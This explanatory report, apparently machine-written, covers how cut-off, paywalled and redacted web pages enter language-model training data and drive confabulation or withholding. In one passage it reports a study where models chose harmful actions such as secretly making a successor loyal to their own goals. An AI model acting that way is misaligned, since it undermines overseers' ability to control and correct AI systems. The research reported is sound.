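# How truncated, paywalled and redacted web pages shape language model behaviour

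## Three ways a web page reaches a training set incomplete

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large collection of text. Most of that text comes from the web, and many web pages are incomplete by the time they enter the collection. Software may cut a page short because it is too long. A publisher may show only the first lines to readers who have not paid. The page's author or the people who assemble the collection may black out names and passages.

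Pages like these could teach a model two opposite habits. Texts that break off might teach it to stop, or to output a subscription notice, where it could have continued. Texts that rely on facts no longer on the page might teach it to invent such facts. The direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes newspaper teasers. Nobody appears to have published that test, so most of the evidence is indirect, and much depends on what is missing from a page and where.

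### How a model learns from text

Builders train a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text. Software splits every document into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The model reads a run of tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation study of where training text comes from, describes the result as a machine that continues any sequence it receives. The second stage, post-training, turns this machine into an assistant using example answers and rewards for good answers.

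Developers place a special end-of-text token after each document in the pretraining text. The model learns to predict this token like any other, and so learns where texts stop. The trained model writes one token at a time, and the software stops when the model produces the end-of-text token. In the training set, that token follows whatever text was collected from a page, whether it is a complete article or a two-sentence teaser.

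### One article's way from server to training set

Suppose a local newspaper publishes a 900-word article about a town council's vote to close a library. The article would most likely enter a training set through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and offers its archive for free. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 64% used a filtered version of that archive. The November 2026 crawl alone holds 2.2 billion pages.

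The article may be missing from the training set entirely. Site owners can turn crawlers away with a file called robots.txt, and Burns (2026) warns in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* that the default settings of web hosting and security services now often block crawlers without the owner noticing.

If the crawler does get through, it downloads the page up to a size limit. Common Crawl's *Content is truncated* explains that a limit is needed because some addresses serve endless streams, such as internet radio. The limit was 1 mebibyte, roughly a million characters, until March 2025, and is now 5 mebibytes. *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Nagel and Vaughan, 2025) puts the share of ordinary web pages cut short at 2.2% before the change and 0.04% after it. The limit counts a page's code as well as its words, so even a fairly short article can exceed it if the page carries enough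 code. The change does not affect older captures, which are still used for training. The training data for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, includes pages from 104 crawls made between 2013 and the end of 2024, all before the limit was raised.

Text can also be missing from the download because the server did not send it with the page. Many sites use JavaScript, small programs that run in the reader's browser, to load more text once the page is open. A crawler that ignores JavaScript misses this text, as Google's *Dynamic rendering as a workaround* notes, even where every human visitor can read it for free. For example, it would miss the rest of the library article if a "read more" button had to fetch it. Text can also be left on other pages. The newspaper's front page might show only the first sentence of twenty articles, each with a link to the rest. Common Crawl only samples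 the pages of a site, so its archive can include an excerpt without the full article.

The next step is text extraction, which turns the page's code into plain text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, and dataset builders can also run their own extraction on the raw download. Good extraction software removes boilerplate such as menus and cookie notices, but it may also remove "Subscribe to continue reading", which leaves the teaser in the text without the only sign that it is a teaser.

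Builders then filter and deduplicate the raw text, which removes most of it. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) started from 1.6 trillion tokens and kept 200 billion. These filters may not catch a teaser. The pipeline in *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a paper on small models for phones and similar devices, has a length filter that keeps documents of 50 to 100,000 words. That filter would remove a 30-word teaser of the library article but keep a 150-word one. Some pipelines also delete repeated passages within a page, which can leave a gap in a text that was complete when it was collected.

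The last cut happens inside the builders' own software. A model trains on sequences of a fixed length, typically several thousand tokens. A common method is to join all documents end to end, with an end-of-text token after each, and chop the stream into equal pieces regardless of where documents begin or end. If a chop lands in the middle of the library article, one sequence ends halfway through the article with no end-of-text token, and another opens with, say, "She said the roof was the deciding factor", without the paragraph that introduced her. That paragraph is the grounding context, the earlier text on which the later statement depends. Unlike a teaser, this cut leaves both halves in the collection, though they may never appear in the same training sequence.

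### What a paywall leaves for the crawler

*Keeping out the Masses* (Papadopoulos, Athanasakis and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes hard paywalls, which admit only subscribers, from soft or metered ones, which allow a certain number of free articles, for example five a month. Once a reader has used up the free articles, some publishers still show a teaser, the opening sentences of the article, above the subscription offer. Google's *Flexible Sampling general guidance* calls this a "lead-in" and recommends it.

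The free preview of a paywalled article often ends mid-sentence. The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei makes the first 200 words or half of each article free, whichever is shorter, according to *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models* (Ishihara and Takahashi, 2024). In the paper's sample of 1,000 articles, only 25 free previews ended with a full stop.

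A crawler may download more of a paywalled article than a reader sees, depending on whether the server or the reader's browser enforces the paywall. With a server-side paywall, the newspaper's server checks for a subscription before it sends the full text, so a crawler without a login gets only the teaser. With a client-side paywall, the server sends everyone the whole article, and a script in the reader's browser then covers it. CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) lists the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg as server-side, and MIT Technology Review, National Geographic and the Philadelphia Inquirer as client-side.

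Papadopoulos and colleagues took apart one popular client-side product, Tinypass. Slightly simplified, a visit goes like this:

1. The browser asks the newspaper's server for the page.
2. The server sends the page, article included, with a reference to the Tinypass script.
3. The browser fetches that script from Tinypass.
4. The script checks for ad blockers and automated browsers, and works out an identifier for the visitor from details such as installed fonts.
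5. It sends all this to Tinypass, which replies with, among other things, the number of free articles left.
6. The script leaves the article visible, or hides it behind a subscription offer.

On the pages studied, nothing restricted the text before the last step, so a reader could get around the paywall by blocking the script. A crawler that never runs scripts stops after step two and gets the full article.

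In *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, Nayak (2025) asked on Common Crawl's mailing list how the organisation's crawler handles paywalled sites. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl answered that the crawler obeys robots.txt, never logs in and never sends cookies. He added that some paywalls exist only for visitors who run JavaScript, and that on those sites the crawler "will have no idea that there is a paywall". Metered paywalls should often fail to block the crawler too, because a meter that relies on scripts or cookies can't count its visits.

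Publishers send out text they mean to sell partly so that people can find it through search engines. A search engine's crawler cannot fill in a payment form, as Google's *Update to First Click Free* (2009) points out, and an article that the crawler cannot read is hard to find. Google therefore ran a programme in which publishers opened their subscription articles to its crawler. It still publishes instructions for labelling the paid part of a page, and the sample page in its *Structured data for subscription and paywalled content (CreativeWork)* includes both the free and the paid text in its code. In *Fix Search-related JavaScript problems*, Google warns that hiding text by script is not a reliable way to limit access.

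This became a public dispute in November 2025, when The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl's archive contains millions of articles from paywalled newspapers and magazines, for the reason just described. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises the charge. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) replied that the organisation does not go "behind paywalls" and uses no method to evade restrictions. The two accounts of the mechanism are compatible, because the crawler can collect text that the publisher meant to sell without evading any restriction. The Wall Street Journal does not quite fit this explanation, since it is among The Atlantic's examples but CJR lists its paywall as server-side. The archived copies could date from before a change of paywall, or be articles the newspaper had made free, but neither source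 confirms either possibility.

Only a server-side paywall reliably produces an incomplete document. If the library article sits behind a client-side paywall, the model may well have trained on all 900 words. The same applies to study sites that show a homework question to everyone but the worked answer only to subscribers. The crawler collects both if a script hides the answer, but if the server withholds it, the training set gains a question followed by nothing or by an invitation to sign up.

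### Where the gap is, and whether anything marks it

Redaction mostly removes text from the middle of a page, whereas paywalls and size limits mostly remove the end. A court may publish a ruling with "[REDACTED]" in place of a witness's name, and text extraction keeps that string like any other word. If a black bar in a scanned or typeset document is only a drawn shape, extraction can skip it and join the text on either side. If the words are still underneath the bar, extraction may recover them, much as a crawler picks up the article under a script paywall. Dataset makers also redact collected text, usually for privacy, by replacing e-mail addresses, telephone numbers or names with a placeholder such as "[NAME]", so the same string can recur across millions of unrelated documents.

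A gap is marked if something, such as a notice, an ellipsis or a placeholder, shows that text is missing. Otherwise it is silent. Combining this distinction with the position of the gap gives six cases.

| Position of the gap | Marked | Silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Second page of a magazine article, headed "continued from page 1" | Later part of a long report, after the split into sequences |
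| Middle | Court ruling with "[REDACTED]" in place of a name | Released memo whose black bars disappeared in text extraction |
| End | News teaser followed by "Subscribe to continue reading" | Very long page that the crawler cut at its size limit |

A marked gap can become silent before the text reaches the model, as happens with the library teaser when extraction strips out the subscription notice. A document can also have more than one gap. Google's instructions allow for pages with a free section between two paid ones, and a server that withheld the paid sections would send a text missing both its beginning and its end. Some gaps are hard to classify as marked or silent. A teaser that stops after "according to" has no notice at the end, but any human reader can see that something should follow.

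### Confabulation and withholding

Suppose the teaser of the library article reads, "The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library. The deciding argument, according to two councillors, was". A model given this text has to produce what comes next.

The model might continue with "the cost of a new roof, which surveyors put at £1.4 million." If it does not have the rest of the article, this is confabulation, which means inventing fluent text to replace content the model lacks. The sentence is plausible, and a reader cannot tell from the wording that the surveyors and the sum do not exist. If the model had trained on the full article and reproduced the real next sentence, that would be memorization instead. The model might also continue with "Subscribe to continue reading." This is withholding, which also includes stopping abruptly or leaving a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]"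 where the model could have given the content.

Both words describe only the output, not any intent. Pretraining rewards likely continuations, and a pretrained model is producing one whether it invents the roof or prints the subscription notice. Neither is always a fault. A novelist wants invention from the same model, and stopping is the honest response to a question about an article the model was never given. They become faults when a made-up figure passes for the newspaper's reporting, or when an assistant breaks off its own essay with an invitation to subscribe.

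## What next-token training predicts for a missing ending, beginning or middle

A pretrained model may continue the library teaser with an invented roof or with "Subscribe to continue reading", depending on which continuation training made more probable. We can work out which one in theory for an idealised model that fits its training text well.

### The training loss, and a teaser that occurs 1,000 times

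At each position in the training text, the training program takes the probability q that the model gave to the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, −log q. The penalty is zero if q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. The sum of these penalties is the training loss, also called cross-entropy:

loss = − Σ log q(next token | preceding tokens)

In a large collection of text, the same run of words often has several continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which might continue with "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother". The loss has two parts. One measures how varied the continuations are, and no model can reduce it. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and it is zero only if the two match for every context.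 According to *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (Sathe and Sarawagi, 2024), once training has converged, the probability of each word after "The United" should equal the share of cases in which that word follows.

Suppose the library teaser occurs 1,000 times in a training set because many sites carry it. In 700 copies a subscription notice follows, and in 300 the rest of the article does. If the notice counts as a single token, a model that gives it probability q has an average penalty of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q) at this point. The penalty is 0.69 for q = 0.5, 0.61 for q = 0.7 and 0.76 for q = 0.9, and it is lowest at exactly q = 0.7. The model should therefore print the notice 70% of the time if the software draws tokens according to the model's probabilities, and every time if the software always picks the most probable token.

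The prediction changes with what the dataset builders do to the 700 stubs, the copies that lack the rest of the article.

| Processing | Copies left | Prediction after the teaser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 700 with notice, 300 complete | Notice, 70% |
| A filter removes 90% of the stubs | 70 with notice, 300 complete | Notice, 19% (70 of 370) |
| Deduplication keeps one copy of each version | 1 with notice, 1 complete | Notice, 50% |
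| Extraction strips only the notice | 700 that simply end, 300 complete | End-of-text token, 70% |

If the paywall notice has been stripped, the end-of-text token directly follows the teaser, so the model learns to stop there. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives the general rule that the probability of stopping after a passage is the share of texts beginning with that passage that end there. The model's output therefore still leaves out the rest of the article, but the reader no longer sees a notice explaining why.

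If every copy of the article is behind a server-side paywall, all 1,000 copies are stubs. A filter that removes 900 of them leaves 100 stubs and no complete copy, so a notice still follows this exact teaser every time. The filter can help only because models generalize across passages. Long passages seldom repeat, so a model has to apply to one opening what it learned from similar ones. In practice, its prediction depends on how often similar openings lead to a notice across the whole collection.

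Pooled predictions of this kind can still match frequencies, a property called calibration. In a calibrated model, for example, about 70% of the predictions given a 70% probability turn out to be correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) checked this in over 650 tests on models from four families in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the largest group's share with how often it was correct. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The researchers suggest that training tends to correct miscalibration because doing so is an easy way to reduce the loss. If a model's 70% answers are right only 60% of the time, lowering their probability is one such correction. The questions were trivia and mathematics, so the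 result supports the frequency argument in general but not any particular figure for news teasers.

### Why missing endings differ from missing context

The training loss has one term for each token in the training set. Text behind a server-side paywall is not in the set, so the hidden paragraphs have no direct effect on what the model learns. If the model continues past the teaser, its probabilities come from what it learned from other articles. For example, if the teaser is about a library closure, "the cost of a new roof" is a likely continuation, whether or not it is true, because reports on other closures often mention building costs.

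The teaser of a paywalled article doesn't train the model to predict claims whose basis has been removed. Up to the cut, each token follows the same tokens as in the complete article, so the predictions are the same. At the cut, the model has to predict a notice or the end-of-text token, and neither depends on what the hidden paragraphs contain. After that, the page adds no more terms to the training loss.

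A missing beginning does force it to. Take the training sequence that opens with "She said the roof was the deciding factor":

1. In the full article, an earlier paragraph introduces the councillor and the dispute over the roof, which makes "roof" fairly easy to predict.
2. The cut removes that paragraph but leaves the sentence, so the loss still has a term for "roof".
3. The model can reduce this term only by making "roof" more probable in a context that gives no reason for it, or by memorizing the passage.
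4. Over many such fragments, the model learns that specific claims can follow text that does not support them.

*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term "grounding context", argues that a model trained on truncated documents may ignore this context even when a user supplies it. In one example, a cut separates the definition of `DecoderModel` from the line that uses it. The model learns to write `DecoderModel` with no definition in view, and may later do so for a user whose own code imports `EncoderModel`. In another, an earthquake report gives the time as Monday at 7 a.m., but the summary that mentions "Monday morning" falls in the next training sequence. The paper's example of a lost ending has a milder result. The text breaks off between a conference's name and its venue, so the model doesn't learn where the conference took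 place. The paper also gives a proof for a toy model of binary sequences, but does not claim a rigorous theory for real language models.

A missing middle affects the text after the gap in the same way as a missing beginning. If a ruling replaces a witness's name and job with "[REDACTED]", later sentences may still depend on them, for example by mentioning "the driver's route". Marking the gap should affect what the model learns. The marker is part of the context, so the model can learn that unsupported details tend to follow "[REDACTED]" in particular. After an unmarked gap, the context looks like ordinary complete text, so the model can learn to produce unsupported details after complete text too. This difference follows from the frequency argument, but its size does not.

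*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical version of the problem, in which a model imitates someone with more information than it has. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which is which always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show the expert's choice and the result, but not what the expert was told. It correctly gives each box a probability of one half before the expert chooses, and correctly predicts a prize afterwards. When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random but still predicts a prize with certainty, because a prize followed the choice in every recording. The correct probability is one half. The model makes this error because it treats its own random choice as if an informed expert had made it.

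*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies this to text. Asked about a research paper, a model with no information on the author might output "Maxwell" at random. It then predicts the next words from text that includes that name. In the training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author. Similarly, once a model has written "roof" after the library teaser, mentions of surveyors and a price become likely too.

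The asymmetry has two limits. First, complete articles also contain claims that can't be derived from the preceding text. If the full library article does give a repair bill, the first mention of the sum is unpredictable even with every paragraph in place, because it depends on information that only the reporter had. Every document has this problem, and missing context adds to it by leaving sentences written as though the reader already had the information.

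Second, a missing ending can become a missing middle if other text follows the cut. Suppose the newspaper lets everyone read the comments below the paywalled article, and several readers complain about the roof. If extraction keeps the comments, the model is trained to predict remarks about paragraphs that are missing from its context. The argument that teasers are harmless in this respect holds only if nothing after the cut depends on the hidden text.

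### Facts that appear only once

A missing ending still deprives the model of facts that a user may later ask about. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a minimum rate at which a calibrated model produces false but plausible statements, or hallucinations. The result covers arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern reveals, such as what a particular person ate last Tuesday. It does not cover systematic facts such as sums, which a model can learn to work out. The minimum depends mainly on the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training documents.

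Suppose ten reports each give the reason for a library closure. Four are about Maple Street, three are about Hill Road, and each of the other three is about a library that no other report mentions. The monofact rate, which is the share of reports whose fact appears only once, is 30%. The classical Good-Turing estimate gives roughly the same chance that the next report from the same source will contain a fact not found in the first ten. A calibrated model should therefore put about 30% of its probability on statements it has not seen. It cannot distinguish true statements from false ones here, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements.

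With n training documents, the bound below holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

For ten reports, the last term is about 2.2, which is too large for the bound to be informative. For a million reports in the same proportions, it falls to 0.007. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the third term is 0.0003, and a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate at least 29% of the time. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document contains at most one fact, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt.

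More text does not easily remove the problem, because rare facts keep turning up. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) notes that when a few items are very common and most are rare, even a very large collection will contain new things that appear only once. Working within Kalai and Vempala's framework, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that a model hallucinates only if it gives some probability to statements outside its training data, and that if it does, it will hallucinate with high probability. A model can therefore avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration, but only if it then sticks to statements it has seen. Miscalibration can also increase hallucination. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found this effect when the miscalibration came from noise added during training to limit the influence of any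 single document. The experiment used a small model and 25,000 synthetic statements, of which 2,000 were true.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that respond to prompts and may answer "I don't know". It defines a singleton as a prompt that appears with an answer exactly once in the training data, not counting answers of "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a pretrained model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time.

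Whether this covers a fact that a teaser announces but never states, such as the deciding argument in the library vote, depends on what counts as the prompt. If the prompt is the teaser itself and the subscription notice counts as a form of "I don't know", the example is not a singleton, and a well-fitted model responds with the notice and makes no error. Such examples lower the calculated error rate. With 200 singletons among 1,000 training examples, the rate is 20%, and adding 1,000 teasers with notices reduces it to 10%. The model is no better at birthdays; the rate falls because the average now includes many prompts on which the model abstains.

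Kalai and Vempala remark in a footnote that a model is unlikely to break off with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training data contain no such retractions. A teaser followed by a paywall notice is an unusual kind of retraction, because it leads readers to expect a fact that the page then leaves out.

If the prompt is an ordinary question, such as "Why did the council close the Mill Road library?", the teaser doesn't help. The answer appears nowhere in the training data, so it is not a singleton either, and the monofact rate does not estimate how many such facts there are. That estimate works when facts are missing by chance, but a server-side paywall removes the same fact from every crawl. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. The reason for the library vote would not qualify, so a model that guessed it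 correctly would still count as hallucinating. The bound therefore leaves out facts that exist only behind a paywall. Any definite answer about them is a guess, so the error rate could be far above the monofact rate.

The result applies directly if the fact appears once elsewhere. For example, if a local blog mentions the roof in a single post, the fact becomes a singleton.

### From imitating pages to answering users

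These predictions all concern a pretrained model that continues web text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how developers can turn a pretrained model into a rudimentary assistant by presenting the user's request as one turn of a dialogue and letting the model write the next. The model is still predicting text, but the text is now a conversation with a helpful assistant. If subscription notices follow 70% of the copies of a news teaser but almost never follow a question in a dialogue, a model that matches these frequencies would usually produce the notice after the teaser and almost never after the question.

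Post-training widens the gap. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) compares how two versions of a small Mistral model respond to the same instruction. The pretrained version continues it as if it were part of a document, while the post-trained version answers it. Post-training can also stop a model's probabilities from matching actual frequencies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of another Mistral model. The pretrained version and one further trained on example answers were reasonably well calibrated. The third, also trained on preferences between pairs of answers, was significantly miscalibrated.

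Some of this pressure discourages withholding. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. When "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3. If a wrong answer lost a point, the expected score would be −0.4. Developers who optimise for the usual scores may therefore train models out of both stray subscription notices and honest admissions that they don't know.

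The content of pretraining documents can still affect an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the documents about AI. They gave the models scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The baseline model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model whose training text included about 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

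Another model in the study had trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI. It did worse than the baseline before post-training, at 51%, but better afterwards. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make a behaviour easier for post-training to target. This kind of reversal is hard to predict from pretraining frequencies alone.

These documents also had an obvious connection to the assistant because they described how AI systems behave. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar experiment, in which a model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German. A newspaper teaser describes no assistant, so there is less reason to expect the model to apply the teaser's subscription notice to its own answers. There is more reason to expect this when a user pastes in a teaser and asks for the rest,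 because the prompt then contains the text that the notice followed in training.

Habits learned from missing context can affect an assistant more directly, because an assistant summarising a user's document depends on earlier text in the same way as a model predicting the second half of an article. If pretraining has weakened the model's use of earlier text, post-training has to repair it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work suggesting that this may be difficult, because behaviours acquired in pretraining can be hard to remove later and some forms of reinforcement learning tend to keep a model close to its pretrained version.

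## Audits of how much training text is cut off or behind a paywall

If a model's continuations follow the frequencies in its training text, the next step is to count how often article openings in a real training set are followed by a notice, an abrupt end or the rest of the article. Published audits don't make this exact count, but they measure related things. Some count files that the crawler cut off, others estimate how much text comes from sites with a paywall, and a few label individual pages as incomplete.

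### Web pages and PDFs above the size limit

In March 2025, Common Crawl raised its file size limit from 1 to 5 mebibytes, which almost ended the truncation of ordinary web pages. PDFs tend to be larger, and Nagel and Vaughan report that 6.8% of them were still cut short in March, down from 25.7% in February. The March crawl fetched almost the same number of pages as February's but 13% more data, so the old limit had removed a lot of content from a small number of large files.

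Truncation damages the two formats differently. The code of a web page runs from top to bottom, so extraction software can still read everything before the cut. The extracted text then ends early, with nothing to mark the missing part. Sometimes the reader loses nothing, because the missing part held only scripts or a footer. Nagel and Vaughan counted files rather than words, so their figures don't measure how much text the old limit removed.

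A PDF is a collection of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and images, with a table that lists where each object starts. The table is normally at the end of the file, so truncating the file removes it. Some programs then cannot open the file. Others rebuild the table from the objects that remain, but if a page's text was in the part cut off, they find a page with no words.

In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, Foppiano (2026) measured how much text this truncation affects. The measurement requires both the cut and complete versions of the same files, which a public collection from SafeDocs, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, makes possible. SafeDocs gathered the PDFs found in a 2021 crawl and downloaded complete copies of the cut ones from their original sites. Common Crawl had cut 1,829,061 of the collection's 7.9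 million files, or 23%, and these hold 63% of its text. The percentages differ so much because long documents are more likely to exceed the limit and also contain most of the words. Files of more than 50 pages are 5% of the collection but hold 54% of its text.

Foppiano then cut the same 1,829,061 files at 1 mebibyte again and ran two widely used extraction programs on the complete and cut versions. The results cover the 1.2 million files that both programs processed and whose complete version contains text.

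| Result for cut files | PyMuPDF | PDFium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed to open | 1.1% | 96.7% |
| Yielded no text | 72.4% | 96.8% |
| Share of the original text recovered | 11.4% | 1.4% |

On complete files the two programs agree to within 1.7%, so the difference comes from how they handle damage. Multiplying the 63% by the share that each program fails to recover gives a loss of 55–62% of all the text in the collection. A dataset builder who uses PyMuPDF could easily miss this loss, because nearly every cut file opens without an error. Software that reads text from page images can't recover the missing text either, because it can only draw a page whose contents lie before the cut.

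About 41% of the files use Adobe's "Fast Web View", which puts the first page and a table at the front so that a partial download stays readable. Even so, PyMuPDF recovered only 1.1% of the text in these files, compared with 18.5% in the others.

The current limit would still truncate 6% of the collection's files, which hold 30% of its text. Most of these files would still be unusable, as PyMuPDF extracts no text from 78% of them and PDFium extracts none from 97%. This estimate relies on file sizes from 2021, but the 6% is close to the 6.8% that Nagel and Vaughan measured in 2025.

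A cut PDF therefore usually adds no text to a model's training set. PyMuPDF extracted some text from about 28% of the cut files. If those files are typical, they make up 6% of all PDFs in the crawl, while for PDFium the figure is below 1%. Only these partly recovered files could teach a model that texts stop midway. The others affect the model only because the training set lacks the facts they contained, such as those in a long government report that exists nowhere else online. Foppiano counted the extracted words without reading them, so some of the recovered text may be garbled.

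Dataset builders can recover some truncated files by fetching them again, as SafeDocs did. Refetching recovered 53.5% of the truncated files in FinePDFs, an open dataset of about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents, according to Foppiano. It works only while the original file is still online, so older crawls are probably harder to repair.

### Text from sites with a paywall

Common Crawl records which files it cut, so they are easy to count. It doesn't record a teaser from a server-side paywall as cut, because the crawler received everything the server sent. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) therefore had people inspect the sites for *Consent in Crisis*, an audit of about 14,000 web domains whose text appears in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open training sets made from Common Crawl's archive.

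The researchers took the 2,000 domains that supply the most tokens in each of the three training sets, which gave 3,950 domains after merging the lists. They also drew 10,000 domains at random from the 10 million that occur in all three sets. Paid annotators labelled all 3,950 of the top domains and 2,000 of the random ones. Among other things, they recorded whether each site had a paywall or a limit on free use.

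Paywalls are common among the largest suppliers of text and rare elsewhere. The annotators found them on 31.8% of the top 100 domains, 24.6% of the top 2,000 and 1.6% of the random sample. Much of the difference is due to news sites and periodicals, which make up half of the top 2,000 domains but only 5% of the random ones. Longpre and colleagues used the two samples to estimate, with 95% confidence intervals, how much of each training set comes from sites with a paywall.

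| Training set | Date of the crawls | Tokens from sites with a paywall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | April 2019 | 4.1% ± 1.1 |
| RefinedWeb | 2008 to February 2023 | 4.9% ± 0.4 |
| Dolma | May 2020 to June 2023 | 10.8% ± 1.2 |

Teasers may make up less than a tenth of Dolma, because the paywall label applies to a whole site, including its free pages. The label also covers metered and client-side paywalls, which often let the crawler collect complete articles. Some sites may also have added their paywall after the crawl, especially those in C4, whose pages were five years old when the audit came out.

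Counting tokens also gives more weight to sites that send the crawler full articles. Suppose two newspapers publish the same number of 900-word articles, but one sends the crawler only 150-word teasers. The teaser newspaper supplies half of the pages but only a seventh of the words. A site that sent only teasers would need an enormous number of pages to rank among the top 100 domains, so the 31.8% suggests that a good deal of full text gets through.

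The Atlantic's investigation also found paywalled articles in the archive from publications including The Economist, the Los Angeles Times and The New Yorker. The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI counted at least 16 million unique records from the newspaper's websites in the archive, according to PPC Land.

Alex Reisner, who wrote the article, searched the archive's files directly. Common Crawl's public search page gave misleading results. For nytimes.com, it showed "no captures" in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contain Times articles. More than 1,000 other domains had the same problem in some crawls.

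In December 2024, Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, that about half of its members' content was gone from the archive. But Reisner also checked the dates on the archive's files, and according to those dates, nobody had modified a content file since 2016.

Common Crawl denied lying to publishers. It said that its archive's file format does not allow later editing without damaging the files. When a publisher asks for removal, the organisation leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. On this account, a search can return "no captures" for a page that is still in the files, and anyone who downloads the files directly can still get the older copies, as Reisner found.

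The dispute was about permission and deletion, so neither side reported how many captured pages hold a full article and how many hold only a teaser. That ratio affects a model's habits more than the total number of captured pages does.

### News sites that block the crawler

A growing number of news sites now disallow crawlers from the whole site, which removes both teasers and full articles from later crawls. Longpre and colleagues traced this through monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file. In April 2024, nearly 45% of the news text in their sample of large domains came from sites that completely excluded at least one of the tracked crawlers, up from 3% a year earlier.

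Many sites that excluded OpenAI's crawlers still allowed Common Crawl's. Among C4's largest domains, sites that excluded OpenAI's crawlers accounted for 25.9% of tokens, while sites that excluded Common Crawl's accounted for 13.3%. The gap may have closed since then. In August 2024, 35.7% of the world's top 1,000 websites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, up from 5% a year before, and by late 2025 Common Crawl's had become the most widely blocked crawler, according to PPC Land.

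The 2026 figures are counts of formal requests. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that a group of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, has opted out of Common Crawl's archive. *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, from their trade association, the News/Media Alliance, sets out the association's demands, including measures to keep AI companies from using publishers' content already in the archive.

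Common Crawl publishes a register of requests not to be crawled. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that it includes the BBC, The Guardian, the Financial Times and Reuters, and that the News/Media Alliance's entry alone covers more than 900 news websites. The register doesn't show what share of all news sites this is, or prove that the crawler stays away from them. Lawyers for another trade body, Digital Content Next, have questioned whether Common Crawl follows the instructions it receives.

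Blocking affects only pages that the crawler has not yet collected. A model such as Olmo 3, trained on crawls from 2013 to 2024, still learns from whatever the archive held before a publisher opted out. In newer crawls, a blocked newspaper's article on the library vote would be absent, and a model could learn about the vote only from other sites that quote or summarise it. The training set would contain fewer facts, but also fewer news reports that are cut off.

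### Pages that look incomplete

Wettig and colleagues came closest to a direct count when they sorted their 200 billion tokens of filtered web text into 24 formats. One format, "Truncated", covers pages with incomplete contents, such as those behind a paywall or a login. It makes up 0.9% of the text, or about 1.8 billion tokens. One popular quality filter would reduce that share to 0.6%, and another would reduce it to 0.2%.

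A large Llama model classified a sample of pages by format, and a much smaller classifier trained on those labels classified the rest. On test pages where the large model was confident, the two agreed 91.8% of the time. That is good for common formats but leaves the size of a rare one uncertain. If the classifier wrongly put 0.3% of all text into "Truncated", those mistakes would make up a third of the class.

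As a count of teasers, the 0.9% includes too much, because the format also covers pages that mainly accompany a video or an image gallery. It also leaves a lot out:

- A page with snippets of several articles, such as a newspaper's front page, belongs to "Content Listing" instead. That format makes up 7.9% of the text and also contains site maps, search results and product catalogues.
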